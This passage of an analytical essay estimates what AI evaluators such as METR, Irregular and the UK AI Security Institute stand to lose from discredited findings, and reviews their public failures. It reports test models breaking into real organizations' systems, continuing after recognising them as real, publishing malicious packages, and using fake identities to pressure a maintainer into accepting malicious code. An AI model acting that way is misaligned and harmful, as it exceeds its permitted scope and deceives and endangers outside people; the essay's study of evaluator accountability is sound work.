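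Redwood can say this partly because its work relies less on company secrets. Shlegeris distinguishes assessments whose conclusions depend on facts that readers never see from those whose conclusions do not. He puts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report in the first group and Redwood's review of how OpenAI trained its models' chains of thought in the second. An evaluator that works like Redwood can be blunt, but it may learn only about problems that the developer is willing to make public.

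Shlegeris points out that if an evaluator can't get enough access and reports its best guess, a developer that is doing surprisingly badly benefits from keeping quiet. If the evaluator instead marks the developer down for secrecy, people may stop taking its ratings at face value. AI Lab Watch, which rates developers on safety, gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible.

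Kalkar and colleagues suggest that "insufficient evidence" should count as a valid finding. The evaluator wouldn't have to guess and would still have something to publish if a developer refused to cooperate. If customers and governments treated that finding as bad news, developers would have less to gain from withholding access.

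## Estimating what each evaluator's reputation is worth

An evaluator that could manage without any one developer still needs people to believe its reports. If people stopped believing them, its loss would depend on its franchise value, V. Evaluators don't publish that figure, but budgets, company valuations and job advertisements allow rough estimates.

### A formula for franchise value

If an evaluator earns the same amount every year until something ends the income, then

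V = R / (d + h)

R is the yearly income above cost that depends on trust. The discount rate, d, measures how much less people value money that arrives a year later. h is the chance each year that the income ends for a reason other than a discredited finding, such as a large donor turning to another cause or a new government closing the program.

The formula adds up the present value of each future year's income. Next year's income is worth R/(1 + d) today. The following year's income arrives only if nothing has ended it by then, so it is worth R(1 − h)/(1 + d)². Each later year is worth (1 − h)/(1 + d) times the year before, and the series sums to R/(d + h). This treats the coming year's income as safe. The earlier calculation for state institutes applied the risk of closure from the first year, so it gives somewhat lower values.

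Suppose two evaluators each earn an R of $4 million this year, and d is 10 percent for both. If h is 20 percent for the first and 5 percent for the second, V is about $13 million for the first and $27 million for the second. The first has about half as much to lose because its funding is more fragile, so it can expect its income to last about five years rather than twenty.

It's hard to know h for a real evaluator. METR's survival so far is only weak evidence that its income is secure. It became independent in December 2023 and is still running three years later, but an organization with a 20 percent yearly risk of closing would have a 51 percent chance of lasting that long, compared with 86 percent for one with a 5 percent risk.

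If donors have firmly promised the next three years of income, a discredited finding can affect only the income after that. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the part of V that the evaluator could still lose is then about a quarter smaller, at $10 million instead of $13 million, or $20 million instead of $27 million.

### Why grants don't equal franchise value

METR's new commitments come to about $24 million a year over three years, but METR has to spend most of that on researchers and computing, and most of those costs would stop if the grants did. Counting all of the money as R would therefore overstate what its franchise is worth, putting it at $160 million at the lower risk of 5 percent.

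The yearly surplus on a tax return isn't a good measure of R either, because it may include money that donors promised for later years.

Setting R at zero because METR has no owners would be just as misleading. If METR closed, its donors would give to something else and its staff would find other jobs, but they would lose the difference between the value of METR's work and the value of whatever replaced it. METR's donors seem to think this difference is substantial, since they committed nearly five times what it had asked for.

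No accounts record that difference, so any estimate of R for a nonprofit needs an assumption about it. The estimates below assume that supporters value a year of trusted work at 10 to 25 percent more than it costs. On a $24 million budget, that puts R between $2.4 million and $6 million. The percentage would be higher if METR is irreplaceable and lower if other evaluators could easily take over.

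### What changes when nobody can take the profits

Klein and Leffler's firm stays honest because its owners want to keep earning profits. *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, a 1980 paper by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, gives a different reason to trust an organization whose work is hard to check. A nonprofit may earn a surplus, but the law forbids it to distribute that surplus to the people who control it. It may pay them reasonably for their work, but it must use the rest for its purpose.

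Hansmann was thinking of cases where ordinary contracts fail because the buyer can't tell what the seller delivered. Someone who pays for food aid in a distant country, for example, won't see whether it arrived. The owners of a for-profit company could deliver less and keep the difference, but a nonprofit's managers couldn't legally take the savings as profit, so they have less reason to cheat.

Donors to an evaluator are in a similar position. They pay for findings meant to protect other people, and they often can't see the evidence. METR tells them that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations "independent and trustworthy". Hansmann's argument is a reason to believe a nonprofit evaluator even if its V is small, because the ban on distributing profits also reduces the temptation, G. If a developer offered METR $2 million for a gentler report, METR's leaders couldn't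 distribute the money to themselves as profit.

This protection is limited because managers can still benefit through generous salaries or comfortable offices, and regulators may not notice. The ban also applies only to money. METR takes no fees from developers, but it might be tempted by continued access to their models and influence over their decisions, and it can have both without distributing any money. Hansmann's argument therefore gives more reason to trust a charity that delivers food than an evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation.

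Apollo Research gave up this protection when it became a company. Its owners can now profit from a good reputation, which gives them more to lose and so increases V, but they can also profit from pleasing a customer, which increases G. Neither Hansmann's argument nor Klein and Leffler's implies that V grew by more.

### Two evaluators that live on grants and public money

METR is the easiest of the five evaluators to estimate because nearly all of its income depends on people trusting it. Even its research that isn't about a particular company, such as its experiment on whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers, is useful only if readers believe the results. V is $5 million if we assume the $15 million budget METR was seeking for 2026, a 10 percent margin above cost and a 20 percent risk of the income ending. It is $40 million if we assume a $24 million budget, a 25 percent margin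 and a 5 percent risk.

The evaluator in the first section's example, with its $60 million franchise, therefore probably had more at stake than METR does. METR's estimate leaves out its free tokens and does not separately value access to unreleased models.

The UK's AI Security Institute has a much bigger budget, but its income depends less on trust. Its planned £60 million a year is about $80 million, and £100 million would be about $134 million. Politics has shaped that budget more than accuracy has, so I assume that only 20 to 50 percent of it depends on people believing the institute, and that the margins and risks are the same as METR's. V is then between $5 million and $112 million.

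The same method gives a franchise value of $0.7 million to $8 million for its American counterpart, CAISI, which has a budget of $10 million a year. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the risk that CAISI's work ends for political reasons could easily be above 20 percent after its upheavals in 2026. For both institutes, these amounts are what the work is worth to the people who run and support it, not money that any official would receive.

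### Two companies with investors

Apollo Research's early grants are a poor guide to its income as a company, and the announcement of its conversion included no revenue figure. As a guess, suppose its evaluation fees and research grants bring in $5 million to $15 million a year, all of which depends on trust. With margins of 10 and 25 percent, V is between $1.7 million and $25 million.

Apollo Research has separate research and product arms, and this estimate covers only the research arm. If Watcher, its monitoring tool, became a large business, a discredited finding could cost Apollo more in lost sales than the rest of its franchise is worth.

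Irregular's public valuation is a poor measure of V. Investors valued the company at $450 million in 2025, and Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported a new round, not yet final, at $1.5 billion. With a 10 percent discount rate and a 5 percent annual risk of the income ending, Irregular would need a steady income of $225 million a year to justify the higher valuation, or $4.5 million above cost for each of its 50 employees.

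Investors obviously expect growth. If income grows by a fraction g each year, the formula becomes V = R/(d + h − g), as long as g is smaller than d + h. With growth of 10 percent a year, Irregular would need income of only $75 million in the first year instead of $225 million. A small change in the growth forecast can therefore affect the valuation more than everything the company earns now.

Much of that expected growth doesn't depend on honest public findings. Globes reports that Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo says the company now also strengthens the defensive abilities of its customers' models and helps train them to be safer. If Irregular grew by selling that help, its valuation would rise while the share of that valuation that depends on public trust fell.

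Two calculations give a rough range for V. The low one ignores growth and uses yearly revenue of $10 million, the most that "millions" would usually mean. If half of that revenue depends on public trust and the margin is 10 percent, V is $1.7 million. The high one assumes that outsiders' belief in Irregular's findings accounts for a fifth of the $1.5 billion price, which makes V $300 million. The high estimate is nearly 180 times the low one, mostly because it includes expected growth.

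Suppose an employee holds 0.2 percent of Irregular, worth $3 million at the reported price. A scandal that halved the price would cost the employee $1.5 million on paper. But the employee would gain just as much from a deal that raised the price by half, even if the deal made Irregular more dependent on the developers it tests.

### How much of Accenture could one evaluation touch?

An estimate of V for Accenture should count only the business that a discredited evaluation could plausibly affect. The company's total value would be a very misleading estimate, since most of its clients would probably stay.

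Accenture stands to lose more than evaluation fees. Tech.eu's *UK AI firm Faculty to be acquired by consulting giant Accenture* (2026) describes Faculty, the business that will do the evaluating, as a company of more than 400 people that advised clients on AI strategy and checked models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Accenture is also a launch partner for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents inside companies, and advertises evaluation as one of the functions the platform standardizes. If people learned that Accenture had approved a dangerous model, clients might reasonably doubt its advice on using such models.

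Suppose that a bad evaluation could affect only 0.1 percent of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in yearly revenue, or $70 million, and that a tenth of this is profit. With a 20 percent risk of that profit ending for other reasons, V is $23 million. If the affected share is 2 percent and the risk is 5 percent, V is $933 million. Accenture could lose far more money than METR, though the loss would matter less to it.

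The earlier Accenture calculation set V to the value of the whole company and L, the share lost, to 2 percent. Here V includes only the business that a bad evaluation could affect, so L should be the share of that business Accenture would lose, which might be half or more. Using 2 percent again would make the expected loss far too small.

Faculty's price offers a rough comparison. Accenture reportedly paid about $1 billion for the company, although MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also notes that the companies didn't disclose the terms. That is at most $2.5 million per employee, compared with $30 million per employee at Irregular's reported price. Faculty's price also covered its consulting contracts and software, so evaluation can account for only part of it.

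### What staff could earn elsewhere

The financial stake of an evaluator's staff is the difference between what they earn now and what they could earn in their next job. If the next job pays more, their stake is negative.

METR used to pay well below what developers now advertise. Its tax return for 2024, summarized by ProPublica, lists eleven officers and key staff, none of whom earned more than about $270,000 before benefits. These figures include some pay from a related organization. METR has since raised its advertised salary ranges, and its *Careers* promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

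METR advertised $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers in 2024. By 2026, it offered more for a *Member of Technical Staff* to build and run its evaluations, and still more for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* to investigate incidents inside developers. The closest comparable jobs at developers are two at OpenAI, one in agent safety and evaluations and one in alignment research, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026).

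| Employer and job | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|
| METR, research engineer (2024) | $180,000–$420,000 |
| METR, evaluation staff (2026) | $286,000–$503,000 |
| METR, incident investigator (2026) | $402,048–$578,583 |
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | $295,000–$500,000 plus shares |
| OpenAI, agent safety and evaluations researcher | $380,000–$500,000 plus shares |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher (2026) | $350,000–$500,000 |

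METR can therefore roughly match developers' salaries, and its salary range for incident investigators is higher than OpenAI's for safety researchers. But it can't match the stock that developers give their employees. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people.

That average probably overstates what a typical safety researcher would get, because a few very large awards can raise it a lot. If a researcher received only a quarter of it, or $375,000 a year, their total pay at the middle of OpenAI's range for agent safety and evaluations would be $815,000. The middle of METR's range for evaluation staff is about $395,000. A METR researcher who could get the OpenAI job would therefore earn about $420,000 a year more if they lost their METR job and moved there.

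Public institutes can offer even less. CAISI's planned research posts pay less than the bottom of OpenAI's range, before counting any shares.

The low estimates for Apollo's and Irregular's franchises, $1.7 million each, are only slightly more than OpenAI's average stock pay per employee for one year. Because ordinary recruitment already involves sums of this size, a developer could affect an evaluator's staff without offering a bribe. There is no public evidence that a developer has used a job offer to influence a finding.

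The pay that METR's staff give up doesn't measure what they would lose if METR failed. METR lists 25 technical staff, and at $420,000 each the total forgone would be $10.5 million a year. Someone who turns down an extra $420,000 must value working at METR by at least that much, but if METR closed, they could take the extra pay. Their overall loss would be only the value they place on the work beyond $420,000. That would be almost nothing for someone who barely preferred to stay, and at least $420,000 a year for someone who would have stayed even if the sacrifice were twice as large.

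The size of the pay gap is uncertain too. Some of METR's staff might not get an offer from OpenAI, and others might refuse on principle to work for a developer. OpenAI's shares could also lose value. Some people move to evaluators despite the lower pay. In late 2025, for example, METR hired the economist Tom Cunningham, who had most recently been a data scientist at OpenAI.

### Professional standing and commitment

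High pay at developers can also make staff more careful, if a discredited finding would keep them from getting those jobs. A researcher might plan to spend three more years at METR and then join a developer. If people discovered that the researcher had ignored evidence, other employers might lose interest, and the researcher could miss out on hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, or more if developers' pay rose.

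This bond is strongest for people whom outsiders can identify. METR expects its incident investigators to spend up to several weeks at a time inside a developer, probably with one to four colleagues. If their report were wrong, people would know roughly whom to blame. A researcher who contributed a few tests to a report by dozens of people would be much safer. So would an evaluator's administrative staff, although they could lose their jobs if the evaluator collapsed.

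Standing is less useful when the likely future employer is the developer that benefited from the mistake, because that developer may not hold a lenient report against the person who wrote it. But the developer might prefer to hire an investigator who found a flaw its own security team missed, so the prospect of a job doesn't necessarily encourage leniency.

Professional standing also motivates accuracy only if errors might be exposed. If heavy redaction means a wrong finding will almost certainly never come to light, a researcher can keep both their reputation and a good job offer. Commitment to the work doesn't depend on exposure, so someone who joined METR to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to report a dangerous ability even if nobody would ever discover they had missed it.

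Commitment, however, is harder to verify from outside. Accepting lower pay is a fairly credible sign of commitment, because someone who cared only about money would probably have taken the better-paid job. But a committed person can still be careless, or can soften a report to keep their access.

### Low and high estimates

The table gives franchise values for the five evaluators. It leaves out the staff's personal stakes, because adding a researcher's possible loss of career to an organization's lost income would combine losses borne by different parties.

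R is yearly income times the share that depends on trust times the margin above cost, except in the high estimate for Irregular, which comes from its reported price. The discount rate is 10 percent throughout. The yearly risk that income ends for other reasons is 20 percent in the low estimates and 5 percent in the high ones. The exchange rate is $1.34 to the pound. Only Irregular's high estimate includes growth. METR's figures include income that donors have already promised, and subtracting it could reduce the amount METR has at risk by about a quarter.

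The yearly incomes for METR, the AI Security Institute and Accenture come from published budgets, commitments or accounts. Apollo's is a guess, and Irregular's is a high interpretation of "millions". The margin and the share that depends on trust are assumed in every row. For METR, the choice of budget and margin changes the result fourfold, and the choice of risk changes it twofold.

| Evaluator | Calculation of R, low | V, low | Calculation of R, high | V, high |
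|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $15 million × 100% × 10% = $1.5 million | $5 million | $24 million × 100% × 25% = $6 million | $40 million |
| Apollo Research, without Watcher | $5 million × 100% × 10% = $0.5 million | $1.7 million | $15 million × 100% × 25% = $3.75 million | $25 million |
| Irregular | $10 million × 50% × 10% = $0.5 million | $1.7 million | None; V is 20% of the $1.5 billion price | $300 million |
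| AI Security Institute | $80 million × 20% × 10% = $1.6 million | $5 million | $134 million × 50% × 25% = $16.75 million | $112 million |
| Accenture, affected business only | $70 billion × 0.1% × 10% = $7 million | $23 million | $70 billion × 2% × 10% = $140 million | $933 million |

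## What happened to evaluators after public failures

Even a reputation worth millions gives an evaluator little reason to be careful if people quickly forgive its failures. The best evidence on L, the share of franchise value that a discredited finding destroys, comes from evaluators and similar organizations that have failed in public. Few of them, however, failed by reporting something false.

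### Irregular's tests reach the real internet

Irregular often tests models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve hidden information. In one of them, the model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check that an invented company name doesn't belong to anyone, but this time they missed a little-known website with the same name.

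The mistake would have been harmless if the test machines had been offline. Developers had told their models that the machines were offline, but a configuration error had left internet access open. In a few runs, a model had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

Anthropic found the problem by reviewing its own tests. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which it describes as a separate incident. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs for anything similar and told Irregular on July 27 what it had found. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company had known that the machines were online. Four developers eventually disclosed break-ins during Irregular's tests.

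| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Anthropic | Three Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations, in six runs |
| August 4 | OpenAI | A model broke into the real website that shared the fictional company's name |
| August 5 | Meta | A model exploited a security weakness in another company's service |
| September 18 | Google | Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May |

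Anthropic considered the attacks on the company with the matching name to be the most serious. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and it continued even after identifying the system as real. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

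In these incidents, Irregular failed to contain the models within the test. Nobody has shown that it reported a wrong result about what any model could do, so its findings haven't been discredited. But the case shows how customers treat an evaluator that has been careless in public.

### Irregular's explanation and its critics

Irregular published its explanation in mid-August. It blamed the company name on a human oversight and said that models had attacked real systems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It had disabled the faulty exercise, was expanding manual review of what models did, and planned a white paper on running such tests safely.

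The low rate is a weak defense because Irregular runs so many simulations. Anthropic's six runs with break-ins out of 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500, though some of the six may not have involved Irregular. At that rate, an evaluator that ran 5,000 simulations before a release would have a 19 percent chance of at least one break-in. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations, and usually has to finish within 48 to 72 hours.

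Irregular's account fits poorly with what developers disclosed. Irregular traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic described three incidents in three different scenarios. Irregular also said in its post that it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google did not comment until five weeks later. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular said more cautiously that it had given "some of the relevant parties" time to finish their disclosures.

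Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy criticized the mistake, telling Semafor that keeping a tested model offline was a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Semafor also reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tested until it had a better way to contain them. That made its tests safer but perhaps less informative, since Irregular itself argues that some attacks are unrealistic without the internet.

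The developers shared the blame. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have checked the internet connections and watched the logs, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said Irregular and the developers hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. In a letter about Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own safeguards, even though Meta had attributed the error to Irregular.

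Irregular also got some blame it probably didn't deserve. Frenkel's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* counted the Hugging Face break-in among Irregular's failed tests, although OpenAI had already said the two incidents were separate. Readers who don't follow the field closely may confuse one failure with another, so an evaluator's reputation can suffer for things it didn't do.

### No lost clients, and a higher price

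Anthropic thanked Irregular and said it looked forward to more joint work, and OpenAI (2026) said it would continue the partnership. Irregular's co-founder, Omer Nevo, told Globes that the company had lost no clients, that its relationships with them were stronger, and that more people were applying for jobs there (*Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, 2026).

Nevo has an obvious interest in saying this, and no developer has published what it pays Irregular. He gave the interview before Google's disclosure, but the timing matters less because Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, so Google would already have known.

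He also said that Google and OpenAI "have become our clients". Irregular had named OpenAI as a partner in September 2025 and was already testing Google's model in May 2026, so the evidence better supports the claim that Irregular kept its customers after the scandal than the claim that it gained new ones.

Investors didn't seem put off either. On September 23, Globes reported that Irregular was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation, more than three times the $450 million reported a year earlier. The venture firms Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading the round. In Globes's view, the publicity had generated excitement about the company.

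There was still no public report by early December that the round had closed. Globes' *Israeli startups raised over $900m in October* (2026) lists rounds as small as $40 million, and Globes' *Israeli startups raised over $900m in November* (2026) lists rounds as small as $53 million, but neither includes Irregular. The lists cover only the largest announced rounds, and companies sometimes keep theirs secret. So investors were discussing a price of $1.5 billion, but they may not have paid it.

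Even a completed funding round wouldn't prove that L was zero, because the valuation would have to be compared with what Irregular would have been worth without the incidents, which nobody can observe. If it would have been worth $2 billion, the incidents reduced its value by 25 percent even though its valuation more than tripled.

### The British institute's own incident

On July 28, 2026, while Anthropic was still contacting the organizations its models had attacked, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the team reviewed the evaluation's 122 runs and found that in ten of them, AI agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6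 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its mistakes were to give no clear instructions about what the agents could do online and to have no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. It admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgment quickly enough. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope.

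AISI stopped the tests within an hour and later published a technical report. The institute promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and an audit of its past evaluations, and planned an independent review by METR. OpenAI said it looked forward to continuing to work with AISI. In October, the government gave AISI an extra £120 million.

There is no sign that AISI lost money or access over the incident. It may have helped AISI, which could truthfully present the agents' deception as the kind of behavior it exists to uncover. Losing control of an AI is embarrassing for an evaluator whose job is to show that AI can be dangerous, but it also makes that job look more important. The same is probably true of Irregular. METR also benefited, since Anthropic approached it about reviewing the Claude incidents too.

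### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

The Irregular and AISI incidents raised doubts about safety. Epoch AI's problem was more directly about whether people could believe its results.

Epoch released FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, when earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. Around the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support to its paper. In January 2025, an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to the change, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems turned out not to have known who was paying.

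Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the time o3 launched, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI could see most of the benchmark problems but had promised verbally not to train on them.

Epoch's failure of disclosure made a finding suspect without showing it to be false. Epoch had a chance to show its independence in April 2025, when OpenAI, its client, released o3 to the public. Epoch tested the model and reported a score of about 10 percent, well below the figure OpenAI had announced. The two tests used different sets of problems, and OpenAI's had probably used more computing power, so Epoch's result didn't prove that OpenAI had cheated. But an evaluator mainly trying to please OpenAI might have been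 slower to publish it.

Epoch AI's largest donor increased its grants after the criticism, and other funders stayed too. Epoch lists donations from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio of $80,000 in September 2024, four months before the criticism, and $85,000 a year later. In December 2025, Schmidt Sciences funded a pilot for a new set of FrontierMath problems. Google DeepMind competes with OpenAI and had good reason to object to OpenAI's access, but it had Epoch test one of its systems on FrontierMath in 2026.

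Epoch depends on mathematicians to write new problems, and some may have quietly declined to work with it again. Any such loss is harder to track because it would not appear in a list of donors and clients.

### Chatbot Arena and its leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into scores, and developers advertise a high rank. It began as an academic project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its operator, LMArena, became a company in 2025.

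In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which argued that Chatbot Arena's ranking favored a few large developers. These developers could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Having more of the site's data also helps a developer learn what voters like, and the researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) had received 30 percent between them.

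Testing many versions and picking the best can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions and chance moves each score up or down by around 10 points (one standard deviation). The best of the 27 will score about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would shrink this advantage, but the developer could already have advertised the higher score.

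LMArena disputed several of the paper's figures. It said it had publicly described its private testing since March 2024, that the testing was open to any developer, and that developers who chose to submit more versions weren't being favored. It also said it made little sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. But it was open to changing how it chose models to show voters. Some of the critics worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the dispute too.

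Three weeks after the paper appeared, LMArena announced that it had raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million. Investors had probably agreed to most of the terms before the criticism, so that round is weak evidence of the criticism's effect. Better evidence comes from January 2026, when LMArena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and reported that its evaluation service for businesses, launched the previous September, was selling at a rate of $30 million a year.

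LMArena's paying customers include the large developers that the criticized practices had favored, and those developers had little reason to leave. The developers who had reason to complain were smaller and provided less of its income.

### Scale AI loses customers

Scale AI, by contrast, did lose customers, although nobody had accused it of being wrong. Scale mainly sells developers human-written and human-labeled data for training models. It also runs evaluations and publishes leaderboards, but those bring in much less money.

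In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Developers that ordered data from Scale were revealing what they were trying to teach their next models, and they now had to worry that a competitor would find out.

Within days of the deal, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17 percent of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. OpenAI was also ending its work with Scale, but had begun to do so before the deal. In July, Scale cut about 200 employees, 14 percent of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Its new chief executive said the company had expanded too quickly, so the lost customers may explain only some of the cuts.

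Google's departure alone suggests that a company can lose around a sixth of its revenue when an important customer stops trusting its neutrality. Meta's investment still valued Scale at about $29 billion, roughly twice its valuation a year earlier, and much of the money went to existing shareholders. An owner may accept losing customers if selling to an interested party pays this well.

The case is relevant to evaluators that developers give internal access. If Accenture or METR passed one developer's secrets to another, even by accident, the first developer would probably react much more strongly than Anthropic did to Irregular's configuration error.

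### Penalties that researchers have measured

Individual cases don't show what would have happened without the failure. Studies of scientists and auditors come closer, because they compare people or companies affected by a scandal with similar ones that weren't.

*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) studied biomedical scientists at American institutions who had to retract a paper. It compared citations to their earlier, unretracted papers before and after the retraction with citations to the work of similar scientists who had published in the same journals and had no retractions. Citations to the earlier work fell by about 10 percent relative to the comparison group.

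The size of the penalty depended on what had gone wrong. Eminent scientists suffered more than less distinguished ones after fraud or misconduct, but not after an honest mistake. This suggests that people with strong reputations have more to lose when they cheat, as we would expect from the argument about franchise value. But citations aren't income, and a scientist could lose 10 percent of them and still keep the same job and grants.

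Another study of retractions suggests that it matters a lot whether authors report their own errors. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) matched papers by authors with a retraction to similar papers by other authors. Citations to the first group's earlier work fell by an average of 6.9 percent a year, but there was no such loss when authors had reported the error themselves. Authors who report their own errors may also be more careful in general, so self-reporting might not have the same effect for everyone.

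The closest parallel to an evaluator that missed a danger comes from German auditing. KPMG approved the 2000 accounts of ComROAD, a company listed on the Frankfurt stock exchange that sold vehicle navigation technology. In 2002, it emerged that ComROAD had invented nearly all of its 2000 revenue, most of it through sales to a Hong Kong firm that didn't exist.

*Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) examined what happened to KPMG's German clients other than ComROAD. Around the days when news about ComROAD came out, these clients' shares lost about 3 percent relative to what movements in the overall market would predict. The losses were larger for companies whose investors had more need of a reliable audit. An unusually large number of clients also dropped KPMG that year.

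Germany was a good place to run this test because its law tightly limits what shareholders can recover from an auditor. Where shareholders can sue for large sums, a scandal might lower clients' share prices because investors expect the auditor to have less money left for future claims. That was much less of a concern in Germany, so the fall in share prices more likely came from doubts about the quality of KPMG's audits.

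The clients' shareholders, not KPMG, lost the 3 percent, so it isn't a direct estimate of L. It shows that investors thought worse of accounts that KPMG had checked. KPMG lost the fees of the clients that left but remained one of the largest audit firms in Germany.

### Why the losses were small

Irregular, AISI, Epoch and LMArena all seem to have suffered little visible damage. The simplest explanation is that demand was growing fast enough to hide it. If an evaluator's income would have doubled in a year, but a failure reduces that doubled income by 20 percent, its income still grows by 60 percent. Nevo said that the volume of Irregular's work with the major developers had grown over the past year. Because growth can explain why the evaluators' accounts look healthy, we can't infer from those accounts whether customers cared about the failures.

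Customers may also have had no good alternative. A developer that left Irregular because of poor containment might have considered AISI, but AISI had its own incident the same week. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the nonprofit Palisade Research, told Frenkel that the world needed companies like Irregular to test models, though with better safeguards. Scale, by contrast, had several large competitors. If more companies learn to test advanced models, L should rise, because customers will be able to leave an evaluator more easily.

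Irregular's failure also differed in that the victims were outside organizations, which had never hired Irregular and so couldn't punish it by leaving. Irregular found no evidence that any customer's systems had been breached or data leaked. By contrast, Scale's customers feared for their own secrets, and the share prices of KPMG's clients fell.

The most important explanation may be that when an evaluator wrongly reports that a dangerous model is safe, many of the people harmed are members of the public, who don't pay the evaluator. The developer might look for a better evaluator if it were also harmed, through lawsuits or lost sales.

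Candor probably helped in some cases. AISI published a detailed account of what it had got wrong, and Besiroglu admitted Epoch's mistake. This fits what Lu and colleagues found about scientists who report their own errors. Candor explains Irregular's case less well, because a customer found the problem and Irregular's account left gaps. LMArena grew even though it rejected much of the criticism.

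Developers also had reasons to be gentle with Irregular. They had cited its tests when they released earlier models, so calling it incompetent would have cast doubt on those releases. They had also failed to notice that their own models were online.

Nobody has shown that any of these four evaluators deliberately misreported a result, so their mild punishment doesn't necessarily mean that reputation has failed to keep evaluators honest. But mild punishment does give them less reason to be careful. Irregular's mistakes were careless, and it seems to have suffered very little for them.

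### What so few cases can't show

The case that matters most is one in which an evaluator wrongly reports that a model is safe, a developer releases it, and people are harmed as a result. None of the cases above is of this kind, and the public reaction to one could be far harsher than anything Irregular faced.

Four mild outcomes also wouldn't rule out frequent severe ones. Even if the cases were independent and typical, a 53 percent rate of severe losses would still produce none in four cases 5 percent of the time. The cases aren't independent, because all four happened within about two years, during a boom in AI spending, and several involved the same developers.

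The sample may also be biased toward well-known evaluators. Journalists notice when one gets into trouble, but a small evaluator could lose its only customer without anyone reporting it. Some losses might not have happened yet. Irregular's customers may become stricter when they renew their contracts, and donors usually wait until a grant ends before withdrawing support.

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest audit firms when its client Enron collapsed in late 2001. It lost many clients within months and stopped auditing public companies in 2002. Its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, though the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Lost trust and prosecution both contributed to Andersen's collapse, so the case doesn't show what lost trust would have done alone.

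Any figure for L is therefore partly a guess, and the figure should depend on the kind of failure. The table applies three values of L to the evaluator from the first section, which had a franchise worth $60 million and a 10 percent chance of exposure.

| Kind of failure | Assumed L | Basis | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake, openly corrected | 5% | Between the AI cases, with no visible loss, and the 10% fall in citations after a retraction | $300,000 |
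| Serious doubt about neutrality, with other evaluators available | 20% | Slightly above Google's 17% share of Scale's revenue | $1.2 million |
| Proven dishonesty about a danger that later caused harm | 100% | Arthur Andersen | $6 million |

The original example assumed L was 50 percent, which gave an expected loss of $3 million. That looks too high for the kinds of failure AI evaluators have had so far, but it could be too low for a proven lie about a dangerous model.

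## What a release decision is worth and what it puts at risk

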